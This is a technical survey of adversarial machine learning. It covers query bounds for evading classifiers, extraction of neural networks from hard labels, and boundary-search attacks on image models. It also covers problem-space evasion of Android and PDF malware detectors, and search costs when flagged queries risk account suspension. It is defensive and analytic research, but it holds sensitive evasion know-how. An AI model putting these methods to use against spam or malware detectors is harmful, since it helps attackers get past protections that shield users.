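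The difficulty in this example comes from the Boolean features. If features could take any value, the inputs that both classifiers flag would form a convex set, and under ℓ1 costs the adversary could evade the filter by changing a single feature. Lowering the feature for one unwanted word from 1 to −19 would have the same effect on the second classifier as deleting all 20 unwanted words. The spammer can't do this because no real message has a feature value of −19.

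### Straight-line distance and uncovered directions

Near-optimal evasion can also be infeasible with continuous features and a convex positive set, if the adversary measures cost as straight-line distance (p = 2). Suppose there are two features, and the adversary gets positive labels for four points at distance 100 from the target, one in each direction along each axis. By convexity, the positive set contains the diamond with these points as corners. Under ℓ1 costs, the diamond is the whole cost ball, so the four labels are enough to show that no evasion costs less than 100. Under ℓ2 costs, the ball is a disc that extends past the diamond's sides. The sides come within 70.7 of the target, so an evasion could cost as little as that. Four more positive labels at distance 100, on the diagonals, raise this lower bound on the evasion cost to 92.4.

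The gaps between queries are much harder to fill when there are more features. With 100 features, positive labels at all 200 corners at distance 100 prove only that the MAC is at least 10.

Nelson and colleagues prove that no choice of queries avoids the problem. Suppose the adversary knows an evasion at cost 100, and every query at a lower cost gets a positive label. The positive set could then be a ball of radius 100 around the target, which would make the known evasion optimal. It could also be the smallest convex set containing the positive queries. If some direction is at an angle of at least φ from every query, the boundary of this smaller set is at most 100·cos φ from the target in that direction. The known evasion could then cost 1/cos φ times the minimum.

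To guarantee a factor of 1+ε, the adversary therefore needs a query within an angle of arccos(1/(1+ε)) of every direction. Each query covers a round patch on the sphere of all directions, and a patch of fixed angle covers an exponentially smaller share of the sphere as the number of features grows. From the area of these patches, Nelson and colleagues obtain

number of queries ≥ ( (1+ε)² / ((1+ε)² − 1) )^((D−2)/2),

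provided that the initial bounds on the MAC are more than a factor of 1+ε apart. For D = 100 and ε = 0.1, the fraction is 1.21/0.21, or about 5.76, and the exponent is 49. These are the results for several levels of precision:

| ε | Guaranteed cost | Angle each query covers | Queries needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 × MAC | 24.6° | 2×10³⁷ |
| 0.5 | 1.5 × MAC | 48.2° | 3×10¹² |
| 1 | 2 × MAC | 60° | 1.3 million |
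| 2 | 3 × MAC | 70.5° | 320 |
| 9 | 10 × MAC | 84.3° | 2 |

With ℓ1 costs and initial bounds of 1 and 100, the adversary could achieve the precision in the top row with 1,200 queries. With ℓ2 costs, a detector that labels 1,000 inputs per second would need more than 10²⁶ years to answer the queries needed for that precision. The same detector could answer 1.3 million queries in 22 minutes, but a spammer limited to 2,000 emails a day would need almost two years to send them.

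These are lower bounds, and the true numbers may be much higher. For example, the formula overestimates the size of the patches, and using their exact area raises the bound for ε = 1 from 1.3 million to about 20 million queries. The formula's bound also grows rapidly with the number of features. For ε = 1, it rises from 13 queries with 20 features to about 10⁶² with 1,000.

The number of queries becomes manageable in the last row of the table, because the corner search from the previous section works for any ε above √D − 1, which is 9 for 100 features. With the same initial bounds, the search takes at most 1,200 queries along 200 directions to find an evasion whose cost is at most 11 times the MAC.

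For other values of p above 1, Nelson and colleagues use a coarser argument. Each query raises some features and lowers others, which gives 2^D possible patterns of signs. Even if one positive label revealed everything about its own pattern, the boundary might be much closer in a pattern that differs from all the queried ones in many features. Ruling this out takes exponentially many queries if ε is below 2^((p−1)/p) − 1, or below 1 for ℓ∞ costs. Under ℓ∞ costs, an adversary with 100 features and ε = 0.1 needs at least 7×10¹⁶ queries. As p approaches 1, the theorem's range of ε shrinks to nothing, which is consistent with the efficient search for ℓ1 costs. For p other than 2, Nelson and colleagues leave open whether an efficient search exists for ε between this range and the much larger values for which the corners are enough.

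### Near-optimal evasion and affordable evasion

An adversary may be able to evade a filter at an acceptable cost even when near-optimal evasion provably needs too many queries. The adversary in the ℓ2 proof starts with an evasion at cost 100. If the positive set is a ball, this evasion is already optimal, and the adversary needs 2×10³⁷ queries only to rule out one that costs less than 91. A spammer whose message is worth 150 can skip those queries, send it at a cost of 100 and keep 50. A search might find a lower-cost evasion, but the spammer can already get past the filter at a profit.

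The bound is more relevant to a spammer whose message is worth only 60. The known evasion, at 100, is then not worth using, and the spammer has to find out whether the boundary comes closer somewhere, perhaps within 40. But that would be an improvement by a factor of 2.5, for which the formula requires only about 5,000 queries. The proof gives the strongest protection against small improvements, which matter least to the spammer.

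Defenders should care about the lowest cost that an adversary can reach with a realistic number of queries. A filter with a MAC of 100 that anyone can evade optimally in 1,200 queries is better than one with a MAC of 40 on which every adversary can get no lower than 80, even though the theory of near-optimal evasion counts the first as easy to evade and the second as hard.

The defender also has no control over the adversary's cost function. A filter that takes 10³⁷ queries to evade near-optimally under straight-line distance may take only 1,200 under ℓ1 costs, so a defender who relies on the exponential bound has to be right about which cost function the adversary has.

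### Boundaries that are not convex

In their position paper, Nelson and colleagues argue informally that classifiers without a convex set are not searchable in general. If the negative set consists of separate pieces, one piece may be arbitrarily close to the target without the adversary noticing. Even if the set is in one piece, its boundary may have many places that are closer to the target than the boundary around them, and a search that improves an evasion step by step can get stuck at any of them.

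A simple construction proves this. The target is at the origin, and the positive set is a large ball around it, except for one narrow tunnel that runs in from the outside. The tunnel ends at a point whose coordinates are all 1 or −1. With D features there are 2^D such points, and tunnels that run straight out from different points don't overlap, so each query can test for only one of them. With 100 features, the adversary may need 10³⁰ queries to find the tunnel. The positive and negative sets are both connected, so a connected set isn't necessarily easy to search.

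The ball can also have any radius, so an adversary who misses the tunnel may end up with an evading instance whose cost is any multiple of the MAC. Convexity rules this out, since for a convex positive set under ℓ2 costs, the corner search always gets within a factor of slightly more than √D of the MAC.

Some detectors without a convex set are still easy to learn completely. Lowd and Meek mention filters that flag any message containing a listed combination of at most k words. The adversary can test each possible combination separately. With 100 words and k = 2, this takes 5,050 queries and reveals the whole filter. Finding the fewest deletions that break up every forbidden combination may still take a lot of computation, but it takes no more queries. The method is impractical for large k, since 100 words form 1.7×10¹³ combinations of ten.

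Support vector machines (SVMs) may have a similar weakness. Some of the training examples, called support vectors, determine an SVM's boundary. Nelson and colleagues point out that if there are only a few of them, an adversary who finds them can reconstruct the classifier. They left open whether this leads to an efficient search for any family of non-linear SVMs.

### From a hard family to one trained detector

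A lower bound on queries applies to a whole family of classifiers, so it is weak evidence that any one detector is secure. No single classifier has such a bound, because an adversary who guessed the right one would need no queries. The bound measures the adversary's uncertainty about which classifier is in use, assuming any member of the family is possible.

For a trained detector, some members of the family are much more plausible than others. Suppose a filter adds up 100 features with equal weights, and the target scores 10 above the threshold. Reaching the threshold by changing one feature means moving a straight-line distance of 10, while lowering every feature by 0.1 means moving only 1, so the corner search does as badly as it can. But an adversary who suspects that the filter is linear can measure the weights, compute the best change and confirm it with one more query.

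The same applies to curved boundaries. The ℓ2 bound is so large because the closest point on the boundary could be in any direction. But training tends to put the boundary between the malicious and harmless examples, so an adversary with samples of legitimate mail would probably start by moving the target towards those samples. If the boundary is closest in that direction, a single line search may be enough, even though the exponential bound still holds for the family.

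*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) replaces the worst case with an average over the classifiers that training might produce. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the task and the learning algorithm, but not the training examples. It makes q queries and then commits to a plan for moving each possible input by at most a fixed distance. In the standard version of the definition, the plan must cause at least half as many errors as a fully informed adversary could, for 99% of training sets.

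Głuch and Urbanke's main lower bound comes from counting. An adversary who makes q yes-or-no queries can get at most 2^q different sequences of answers, and so can choose among at most 2^q plans. If no single plan works against more than one in a million of the classifiers that training might produce, the adversary needs about a million plans to cover 99% of them, and so at least 20 queries. The argument gives a lower bound of 1,000 queries only if no plan works against more than about one classifier in 2^1000. They conclude that defenders should prefer learning algorithms whose boundaries vary a lot with the training data.

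The nearest-neighbour classifier is one such algorithm. It gives each input the label of the closest training example, so each part of its boundary depends only on nearby examples. Głuch and Urbanke analyse an artificial task in which the two classes lie on parallel line segments in the plane. They prove that the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to the number of training examples, because knowing one stretch of the boundary is little help in finding the rest. If the learner instead fits a straight line to the same data, the adversary can locate it approximately with two binary searches, however many examples there are.

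The theorem also requires more of the adversary than the standard definition does. It applies to attacks that achieve a fraction 1 − λ of the possible errors, where λ depends on the distance between the segments. Głuch and Urbanke don't give the value of λ. An adversary who wants only half the possible errors may therefore need fewer queries.

They also study a neural network with quadratic units that has to separate two concentric spheres in d dimensions. The network's boundary is an ellipsoid, which takes about d² numbers to describe, so they expect an attack with about d² queries to succeed. They prove a lower bound on the number of queries that is proportional to d, but only for a simplified model in which all the errors lie in one randomly placed patch. Their argument that the real network is at least as hard to attack relies on a conjecture.

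Under certain conditions, a more accurate classifier also requires more queries. Let δ be the classifier's error rate, and η the share of inputs that a fully informed adversary could get misclassified. If no input near the data has a probability of more than C·δ of being misclassified, averaged over training sets, the adversary needs at least

log₂( η / (3·C·δ) )

queries. Głuch and Urbanke cite an experiment with a quadratic network on 500-dimensional data, with an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰ and about half of its inputs vulnerable to a small change. With C = 1, the formula guarantees that an attack on such a network takes at least 64 queries. That is very little security for a network that makes practically no errors on ordinary inputs.

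The bounds for these learners are exponential in the number of features only if the size of the training set is too. On the concentric spheres, a nearest-neighbour classifier may need more than exponentially many training examples to be accurate. If the bound from the plane carries over to higher dimensions, as Głuch and Urbanke conjecture, the adversary would need a similarly large number of queries, but the defender would first have to collect and store all those examples.

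All of these guarantees depend on keeping the training data secret. If the learning algorithm is deterministic and the adversary has the training set, it can train an identical classifier and plan the attack without any queries. Having only some of the data may still let it plan part of the attack this way. For example, an adversary who obtains all of a nearest-neighbour classifier's training examples from one region knows the boundary there exactly.

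## Beyond convex classifiers: copying the model or searching its boundary

Neural networks and tree ensembles usually have neither a convex positive set nor a convex negative set, so the algorithms for convex classifiers don't apply to them. The adversary has two main options. It can learn a copy of the classifier and search the copy for a low-cost evasion, or it can start from any evading input and reduce its cost by searching along the boundary. Both work on research benchmarks, but neither guarantees an evasion with a cost close to the MAC.

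### What a defender can learn, an adversary can learn

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, argue that any classifier a defender can train is one that an adversary can copy. They call a family of classifiers efficiently learnable if an algorithm can nearly match its best member, whatever distribution P the examples come from. More exactly, the algorithm's error rate must be at most α above that of the best member, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of examples and the running time may grow only polynomially in 1/α and 1/δ. The proof takes four steps:

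1. The defender chooses a classifier from an efficiently learnable family, since otherwise it would have no practical way to train one.
2. The adversary collects inputs from the same distribution P and sees how the classifier labels them.
3. The classifier belongs to the family, so the best member of the family makes no errors on these labels.
4. The adversary runs the learning algorithm on them and gets a copy that disagrees with the classifier on at most a share α of inputs from P, with probability at least 1 − δ.

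The adversary's task is, if anything, easier than the defender's. Real mail rarely fits any simple rule perfectly, but the filter's own labels always fit the filter's rule. The proof needs no convexity and no specially chosen queries, though the adversary has to know the family and the features. (For classifiers that answer at random, Vorobeychik and Li promise only an imperfect copy.)

Vorobeychik and Li tested the idea on naive Bayes and SVM spam filters trained on Enron email, with an adversary that used the same learning algorithm as the defender. The results largely agreed with the theorem, more clearly for the SVM. They attribute this to the SVM being the better learning algorithm, which helps the adversary as much as the defender.

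Their definition doesn't limit how the number of examples grows with the number of features. As with Lowd and Meek's definition, a family can therefore count as easy even if an adversary could learn it only by memorising the label of every possible input. Requiring the number of examples to grow at most polynomially with the number of features fixes this, and the proof still works.

### Why an accurate copy can miss the best evasion

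The copy is accurate on average over P, but evasion moves an input away from where data are common. Suppose all legitimate mail scores between 0 and 3 on some feature, and all spam scores between 8 and 12. The filter blocks everything above 7, and the adversary's copy blocks everything above 4. They agree on all real mail, so the copy's error rate is zero. If the target scores 10 and removing each point has a cost of 1, the MAC is 3, but the minimum cost of evading the copy is 6. With the thresholds swapped, the minimum-cost evasion of the copy would have a cost of 3, but the real filter would block it.

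To get an ε-IMAC from a copy, the adversary needs three more things:

- The real classifier has to label the chosen input negative. One query settles this.
- The copy's MAC must not be much higher than the real one. If it is at most (1+β) times the real MAC, and the adversary finds an input within a factor 1+κ of the copy's MAC, then the result is an ε-IMAC as long as (1+κ)(1+β) ≤ 1+ε.
- The adversary has to be able to minimise the cost on the copy, which can be NP-hard for tree ensembles and neural networks even with full knowledge.

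The second condition is harder to meet. It holds if the copy correctly classifies every input that costs at most (1+ε) times the real MAC, but a low average error rate over all mail doesn't guarantee this. Nelson and colleagues had suggested bounding the difference between the two MACs but left open how to do it.

The definition of learnability allows any distribution, but sampling near the target won't repair the copy if the best evasions occupy a tiny region. For example, suppose the adversary knows that the previous section's filter, which counts listed words, may exempt one particular message. About 4,600 labelled emails are enough to learn this filter to within 0.1%, with 99% probability. If the exempt message makes up at least 0.1% of mail, the adversary will almost certainly see it, and otherwise a copy without the exemption is wrong on less than 0.1% of mail. But that copy gives a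 MAC of 50 when the true value may be 20, and sampling near the target is practically certain to miss the exemption.

This family is therefore easy to learn but hard to evade near-optimally. Under ℓ1 costs, the family of all classifiers with convex positive sets is hard to learn but easy to evade near-optimally, so neither ease of learning nor ease of evasion implies the other.

That undermines Vorobeychik and Li's claim to have addressed, for practical purposes, Nelson and colleagues' question of which families are easy to evade. Their theorem involves neither adversarial cost nor MAC. It does support the weaker conclusion, still important to defenders, that a learned rule is unlikely to stay secret from someone who can get many ordinary inputs labelled. A spammer who wants an evasion with a tolerable adversarial cost, rather than a near-optimal one, may need nothing more.

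Adversaries often use a substitute model without checking its accuracy. An input that evades the substitute "transfers" if it also evades the real classifier. An input that transfers gives an upper bound on the real classifier's MAC, and one that fails uses up a single query.

### What scores add

A detector that returns scores is easier to copy than one that returns only labels. The method that recovers a linear score function from D+1 exact scores also works for any score that is a sum of known terms with unknown weights. A quadratic score in 100 features has 5,151 unknowns, so an adversary can recover it from 5,151 well-chosen queries, even if neither the set of inputs the detector flags nor the set it passes is convex. If a logistic regression returns probabilities, the adversary converts them to log-odds, which are linear in the features. Rounded probabilities make the copy less exact.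 A reported probability of 0.93, for example, could mean log-odds anywhere from 2.51 to 2.67.

Scores also expose the inner structure of a ReLU network. As an input moves along a straight line, the network's output changes at a constant rate until a unit switches on or off, when the rate changes abruptly. At each kink, the adversary knows that the input to some unit is zero. With enough kinks, the adversary can write a system of linear equations for the weights.

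Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, distinguish five levels of feedback, from the label alone to the raw scores of all classes. They note that the leading score-based attacks assume 64-bit precision. With labels alone, the adversary can't see a kink in the score unless it affects the boundary.

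### Recovering a network from labels alone

A ReLU network's boundary consists of flat pieces and can bend where a unit switches on or off. Suppose a detector with two features labels an input malicious if 3 − |x₂| − max(0, x₁) is above zero. For x₁ below 0, the boundary is the two horizontal lines x₂ = 3 and x₂ = −3. At x₁ = 0, the unit max(0, x₁) switches on and both lines turn inwards. An adversary who follows the boundary finds bends at (0, 3) and (0, −3). The unit switches along the line through them, x₁ = 0, which gives its weights up to scale and sign. The adversary still has to find out on which side the unit is active. In a deep network, the adversary recovers the first layer this way, uses it to compute the inputs to the second, and continues layer by layer.

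*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) introduced the first attack of this kind. It took exponential time and, according to Carlini and colleagues, had been demonstrated on networks with at most four hidden units. Their own method takes polynomial time and a polynomial number of queries. They reported extracting all 935,370 parameters of a network with 832 hidden units that classifies images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

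Two later papers weaken that result. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) points out that the adversary has to find bends for every unit, which is difficult for a unit that almost never switches. In the 20-layer networks they trained, the probability of switching the most extreme units fell exponentially with depth. A unit that is always off does no harm to the copy, but the weights of a unit that is always on affect every later layer, so an adversary who can't recover them gets those layers wrong too. Ito and colleagues propose inferring these weights from bends that belong to the next layer.

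Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, add that the experiments on the trained CIFAR-10 network were white-box tests. The program used the network's internals to compute the boundary's slopes and detect switches, which an adversary who sees only labels can't do.

They also found a way to determine a unit's active side without further queries. A unit affects the boundary's slope only on the side where it is active, so comparing the slopes on either side of many bends usually reveals the active side. On a network with five hidden layers of 128 units, using 50 bends per unit identified the correct side for 506 of 510 units, compared with 337 for the older method. This test assumed that everything else was known without error.

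With this method, Ito and colleagues extracted four trained networks using only the labels they output. The networks classify handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and each hidden layer has only 16 units.

| Training data | Hidden layers | Queries | Agreement on random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 99.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 100.0% |
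| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 99.7% |

These networks are small, with about 14,000 parameters each. At 1,000 labels per second, the smaller ones would take two months and the larger ones more than three years. The attack also assumes that the adversary knows the number of layers and units and can submit any real numbers as input, that the network computes with high precision, and that every layer is fully connected. A spam filter that accepts only emails doesn't let the adversary submit arbitrary real numbers.

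Ito and colleagues measured agreement on random noise rather than digits or clothing. The recovered weights were accurate to about one part in 100,000, so the copies probably match the originals much more closely than a low average error alone would guarantee. But the attack left out units that were active on at most 1% of the noise inputs, and some of those units could be active near a particular target.

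*Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) notes that labels can't determine a network's output weights uniquely. For example, adding the same amount to every class's score changes no label. This doesn't matter for evasion, because the MAC depends only on the labels. The paper's implementation uses exact gradients and score differences at some points, so it doesn't show what an attacker could do with labels alone.

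### Searching along the boundary

An adversary who only wants to evade a network can do it with thousands of queries instead of billions. The usual method treats evasion as a choice of direction. Let f(θ) be the distance from the target at which a straight line in direction θ first reaches a negative instance. The adversary looks for the direction with the smallest f, in three repeated steps:

1. Find the boundary in the current direction by binary search.
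2. Tilt the direction slightly in many random ways, keeping the distance the same, and query each resulting input. A negative label means that the boundary is closer in the tilted direction, and a positive label means that it is farther away.
3. Combine the answers into an estimate of the slope of f, and change the direction to reduce the distance.

For example, suppose the target is (0, 0), the cost is straight-line distance, and an input is negative if x₁ + 2x₂ is at least 5. The boundary is 5 away in the direction (1, 0). At the same distance, tilting upwards by 10° gives (4.92, 0.87), which is negative, while tilting downwards by 10° gives (4.92, −0.87), which is positive. The adversary tilts upwards, where the boundary is only 3.75 away. Repeating this leads towards the direction (1, 2), where the distance to the boundary is the MAC, 2.24.

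With thousands of features, the adversary needs many tilts to estimate the slope. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, give 200 tilts per step as typical for Sign-OPT, a widely used method of this kind. Each tilt takes one query, whereas measuring f in a new direction takes several queries for a binary search.

The search stops at a local minimum, which can be much worse than the best evasion. Suppose the positive set is a rectangle that extends 5 to the left and right of the target but only 1 up and down. In the direction (1, 0), the boundary is 5 away, and tilting by less than about 11° only increases the distance. A search with small tilts therefore stops at 5, though the MAC is 1. The ratio between the two grows without limit as the rectangle gets longer. This happens even though the positive set is convex. The corner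 search would have found the evasion at distance 1 by trying four directions.

Restarting the search from other evading inputs may find a better evasion. But if neither the positive nor the negative set is convex, the adversary can't prove, even after many restarts, that it hasn't missed a small region of negative instances close to the target.

### What the convergence results assume

In *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) add momentum to the search, so each step takes account of earlier ones. They call the method ARS-OPT, or PARS-OPT when it also uses substitute models. They prove that after T steps of an idealised version, the expected gap between f and its minimum is at most proportional to 1/T², compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that f is smooth and convex.

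f isn't convex even for a linear classifier, so convexity can't rule out bad local minima. In the example where the boundary is x₁ + 2x₂ = 5, the distance to it is 5 in the direction (10, 0) and 2.5 in the direction (0, 1), an average of 3.75. If f were convex, its value at the midpoint of these vectors, (5, 0.5), would be at most 3.75, but it is 4.19. f depends on a vector's direction and not its length, and a continuous function with this property can be convex only if it is constant. The boundary would then be equally far away in every direction, and no search would be needed. The theorem may help explain why momentum speeds up the search, but it doesn't show that the result is near-optimal for any real classifier.

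Liu and colleagues instead prove a result about how well the search direction agrees with the gradient of the classifier's loss. For changes limited by their ℓ∞ size, they consider directions that raise or lower every pixel value by the same amount. If the adversary picks these directions at random, the number of directions their theorem requires grows exponentially with the number of pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, their formula gives about 1.5×10¹³ directions for an even chance of a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the gradient, assuming the formula's unspecified constant is 1.

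They argue that flipping whole blocks of pixels avoids most of this work, and that matching only some of the gradient's signs is enough in practice. But even matching every sign would just reproduce a simple one-step white-box attack, which gives only an upper bound on the MAC.

### Distances and queries on image benchmarks

In image experiments, the original photograph plays the part of the target instance. The negative set contains either all images with any wrong label or only those with one wrong label that the adversary has chosen. Xu and colleagues tested both versions on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. These are the mean straight-line distances for Inception-v4, a convolutional network, with the number of queries in the column headings:

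| Method | Any wrong label, 2,000 | Any wrong label, 10,000 | Chosen label, 2,000 | Chosen label, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump (2020) | 44.5 | 11.7 | 79.0 | 19.5 |
| Sign-OPT (2020) | 48.2 | 8.8 | 65.2 | 16.3 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.6 | 9.3 | 65.5 | 12.7 |
| ARS-OPT, coarse tilts only | 25.0 | 3.9 | 59.2 | 7.4 |
| PARS-OPT, two substitute models | 9.9 | 3.1 | 43.9 | 12.3 |

Each image has 268,203 pixel values between 0 and 1. A distance of 46.6 means that each value typically changes by 23 brightness steps out of 255, and a distance of 3.1 means a change of about one and a half steps. Coarse tilts vary the image on a grid of 56 by 56 points instead of 299 by 299, so the adversary has far fewer directions to explore.

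The MAC is unknown for these images, but the table shows that some searches were far from optimal. After 10,000 queries, HopSkipJump's mean distance was 3.8 times that of PARS-OPT, so it was at least 3.8 times the mean MAC. The basic version of ARS-OPT did slightly worse than Sign-OPT on the same task, despite its faster theoretical rate. On Swin, a transformer network, ARS-OPT did better, with a mean distance of 7.2 against Sign-OPT's 9.9.

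Some searches also seem to get stuck. On Swin with a chosen label, an older method with two substitute models reduced its mean distance only from 19.3 to 18.3 between 15,000 and 20,000 queries. ARS-OPT with coarse tilts had reached 3.8 by then.

A substitute model saves queries by suggesting which way to tilt. The adversary computes the slope of the substitute's boundary, which takes no queries, and then tests the suggested direction on the real model. A poor suggestion wastes a few queries but doesn't otherwise force the search in the wrong direction. The savings depend on which substitutes the adversary has, as Xu and colleagues' mean distances after 2,000 queries for any wrong label show:

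| Model under attack | No substitute | One substitute | Two substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 46.6 | 14.0 (Inception-ResNet-v2) | 9.9 (and Xception) |
| Swin | 41.9 | 29.3 (ResNet-50) | 12.7 (and ConViT) |
| CLIP | 47.4 | 26.2 (ResNet-50) | 18.7 (and ConViT) |

A substitute closely related to Inception-v4 reduced the distance by 70% for that model, but ResNet-50, a convolutional network, reduced it by only 30% for the transformer Swin. Adding ConViT, which is partly a transformer, reduced the distance for Swin much more. This fits Liu and colleagues' observation that substitutes are less useful when their architecture differs from the real model's. The benefit can also disappear in a long search. With coarse tilts, a chosen label and 20,000 queries on Inception-v4, the mean distance was 7.4 without a substitute and 8.3 with two.

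For a chosen label, the adversary first has to find a direction that leads to that label at all. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, start from an image that already has the label, vary it by rotating, cropping or recolouring it, and test each resulting direction with one query. They measure cost by the largest change to any pixel value (ℓ∞) and count an attack as successful if that change stays below a limit. These are the shares of 1,000 attacks that succeeded:

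| Data and network | Largest change allowed | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.03 | 14.4% | 31.3% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.03 | 2.3% | 5.3% | 30.4% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 0.2 | 17.1% | 24.6% | 40.2% |

The ImageNet limit of 0.2 is generous, since it equals 51 of 255 brightness steps. Starting the search from 30 images of the chosen class instead of one raised the success rate after 5,000 queries from 40.2% to 77.4%. Most of the single-image failures therefore happened because of where the search began, even though evading inputs existed within the limit.

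That makes it hard to interpret the results for networks hardened by training on altered images. On two such CIFAR-10 networks, GuidedRay succeeded in only 5.7% of attacks after 5,000 queries, and none of the four other methods tested exceeded 1.3%. The hardened networks may have a higher MAC, or their boundaries may be harder to search, and success rates at a fixed number of queries can't show which.

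## Constraints the basic theory omits: real objects, costly queries and monitored queries

Every search described so far assumes that the adversary can submit any point in feature space without penalty and without being noticed. A real adversary has to submit an actual email, program or image, may lose an account when the detector flags it, and may face a defender who compares each query with earlier ones. These constraints can make it impractical to come close to the MAC, but in experiments they have often failed to prevent evasion.

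### From feature vectors to working objects

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish attacks in feature space from attacks in problem space, which is the set of actual objects, such as programs or documents. A feature map φ turns each object z into a feature vector φ(z). A feature-space attack looks for a change δ that makes the classifier label φ(z) + δ negative. A problem-space attack looks for a series of edits that turns z into another object with a negative feature vector. The edits have to meet four conditions:

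1. The attacker has the means to make them automatically.
2. The object still does what the attacker wants.
3. It looks plausible to a person who inspects it.
4. The changes survive preprocessing, such as a tool that strips unused code from programs.

Some feature vectors match no object. For example, no working program calls a library function without loading the library. Other vectors match many objects, as when two messages contain the same words in a different order. An adversarial cost function can handle both cases by giving each vector the lowest cost of any object that maps to it, or an infinite cost if there is none. But this function is rarely a weighted distance, so the theorems about convex classifiers no longer apply. The corner search, for instance, has to query inputs that differ from the target in exactly one feature, and there may be no objects that match those inputs.

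An edit that changes one feature often changes others too, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. Suppose a linear detector scores a malicious app 1.5 points above its threshold. Code that displays a map would lower the score by 3, but it also needs the phone's location and a network connection, which raise the score by 1 each. Adding the code therefore lowers the score by only 1, and the detector still flags the app. If the app already uses the network, that feature doesn't change, so the score falls by 2 and the app evades detection. A feature-space attack that changed only the map feature would evade the detector in both cases.

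Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack does, when both must respect the same limits on how features can change. The converse holds if the attacker can produce every permitted change exactly, as with images, where each pixel can vary independently. The first result is useful to a defender because, if a verifier proves that no permitted change to the feature vector evades the detector, then no edit to the real object within the same limits does either.

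They tested such an attack on DREBIN, a linear SVM that detects malicious Android apps from the permissions, web addresses and other components they contain. They also attacked Sec-SVM, a hardened version with more evenly spread weights, which forces an attacker to change more features. The attacker knew both detectors completely and inserted code from harmless apps that never ran, so the malicious behaviour stayed the same. The researchers checked that the altered apps installed and started on an emulator. Every altered app evaded its detector, and producing one took a few minutes on average. (These results exclude apps on which the editing software failed.)

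Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features, but it stopped none of the altered apps. It also detected fewer of the unaltered ones, catching 4,108 of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set compared with 5,330 for DREBIN.

### The PDF malware study

An attacker can also search among real files without first choosing a feature vector. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, did this against two detectors of malicious PDF files. PDFrate, which they attacked through a public re-implementation, was a random forest that used counts, sizes and other properties of a file's contents. Hidost, an SVM with an RBF kernel, used which of 6,087 structural paths occurred in a file. Its designers had built it to resist evasion and reported over 99.9% accuracy.

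The search started with a malicious file and made random variants by deleting, inserting or replacing parts, with the new parts taken from harmless PDFs. It kept the variants with the best scores and altered them again, for up to 20 generations of 48 variants.

Many random edits break the exploit, so the researchers opened each variant in a virtual machine with a vulnerable version of Adobe's PDF reader. They recorded which web addresses and hosts the variant tried to contact, and counted it as an evasion only if it showed the same malicious behaviour as the original. This check took most of the computing time.

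| | PDFrate | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Detected before the attack, of 1,384 malicious files | 1,378 | 502 |
| Evaded, of 500 files that both had detected | 500 | 500 |
| Average search time per file | 16 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Files whose variants also evaded the other detector | 2 | 388 |

Hidost missed almost two thirds of the files before the attack began. The researchers had rewritten the files with their own software, which may account for some of the misses. In any case, Hidost's reported accuracy was a poor guide to its performance on a different selection of files.

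The detectors were easy to evade because they relied on accidental differences between harmless and malicious files. For example, PDFrate treated the absence of fonts as a sign of malware because malware writers had seldom included any text in their PDFs. Inserting pages from a harmless document into one malicious file raised the number of fonts from 0 to 70 and lowered the file's score from 0.998 to 0.43, below the threshold of 0.5, and the exploit still worked.

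Hidost's designers tested it against attackers who could only add content, because they assumed that removing any would break the exploit. Xu and colleagues found 2,859 evading variants, most of which combined additions with deletions. But 761 of them only added content, so Hidost was vulnerable even under its designers' assumption.

The study doesn't try to minimise the cost of evasion, so its results are upper bounds. One series of 85 edits changed only 23 features, so many of the edits were superfluous. The attacker also saw exact scores and could test variants offline, where no defender would notice. The search against PDFrate took less than six days at about 1,000 variants an hour, which works out to fewer than 300 variants per file on average. That would be a small number if queries carried no penalty, but a large one if the attacker might lose an account each time the detector flagged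 a variant.

### When a flagged query costs an account

The theory counts all queries equally. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is wrong for detectors of malware or forbidden images, because a user who keeps submitting material that the detector flags may be suspended. They propose measuring the cost of a search as

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

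where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that get a positive label, c₀ is the cost of any query, and c_flagged is the additional cost of a flagged one.

Under this measure, binary search is no longer the obvious way to find the boundary along a line. About half of its queries fall on the positive side. An adversary can instead start from the known negative instance and move towards the target in small steps until the first positive label. A compromise takes large steps first, then goes back one large step and continues with small ones. If there are 10,000 possible positions for the boundary, the methods compare as follows:

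| Method | Queries, at most | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 14 | about 7 |
| Large steps, then small steps | about 200 | 2 |
| Small steps only | 10,000 | 1 |

This is the puzzle of breaking as few eggs as possible to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, and it explains the paper's title.

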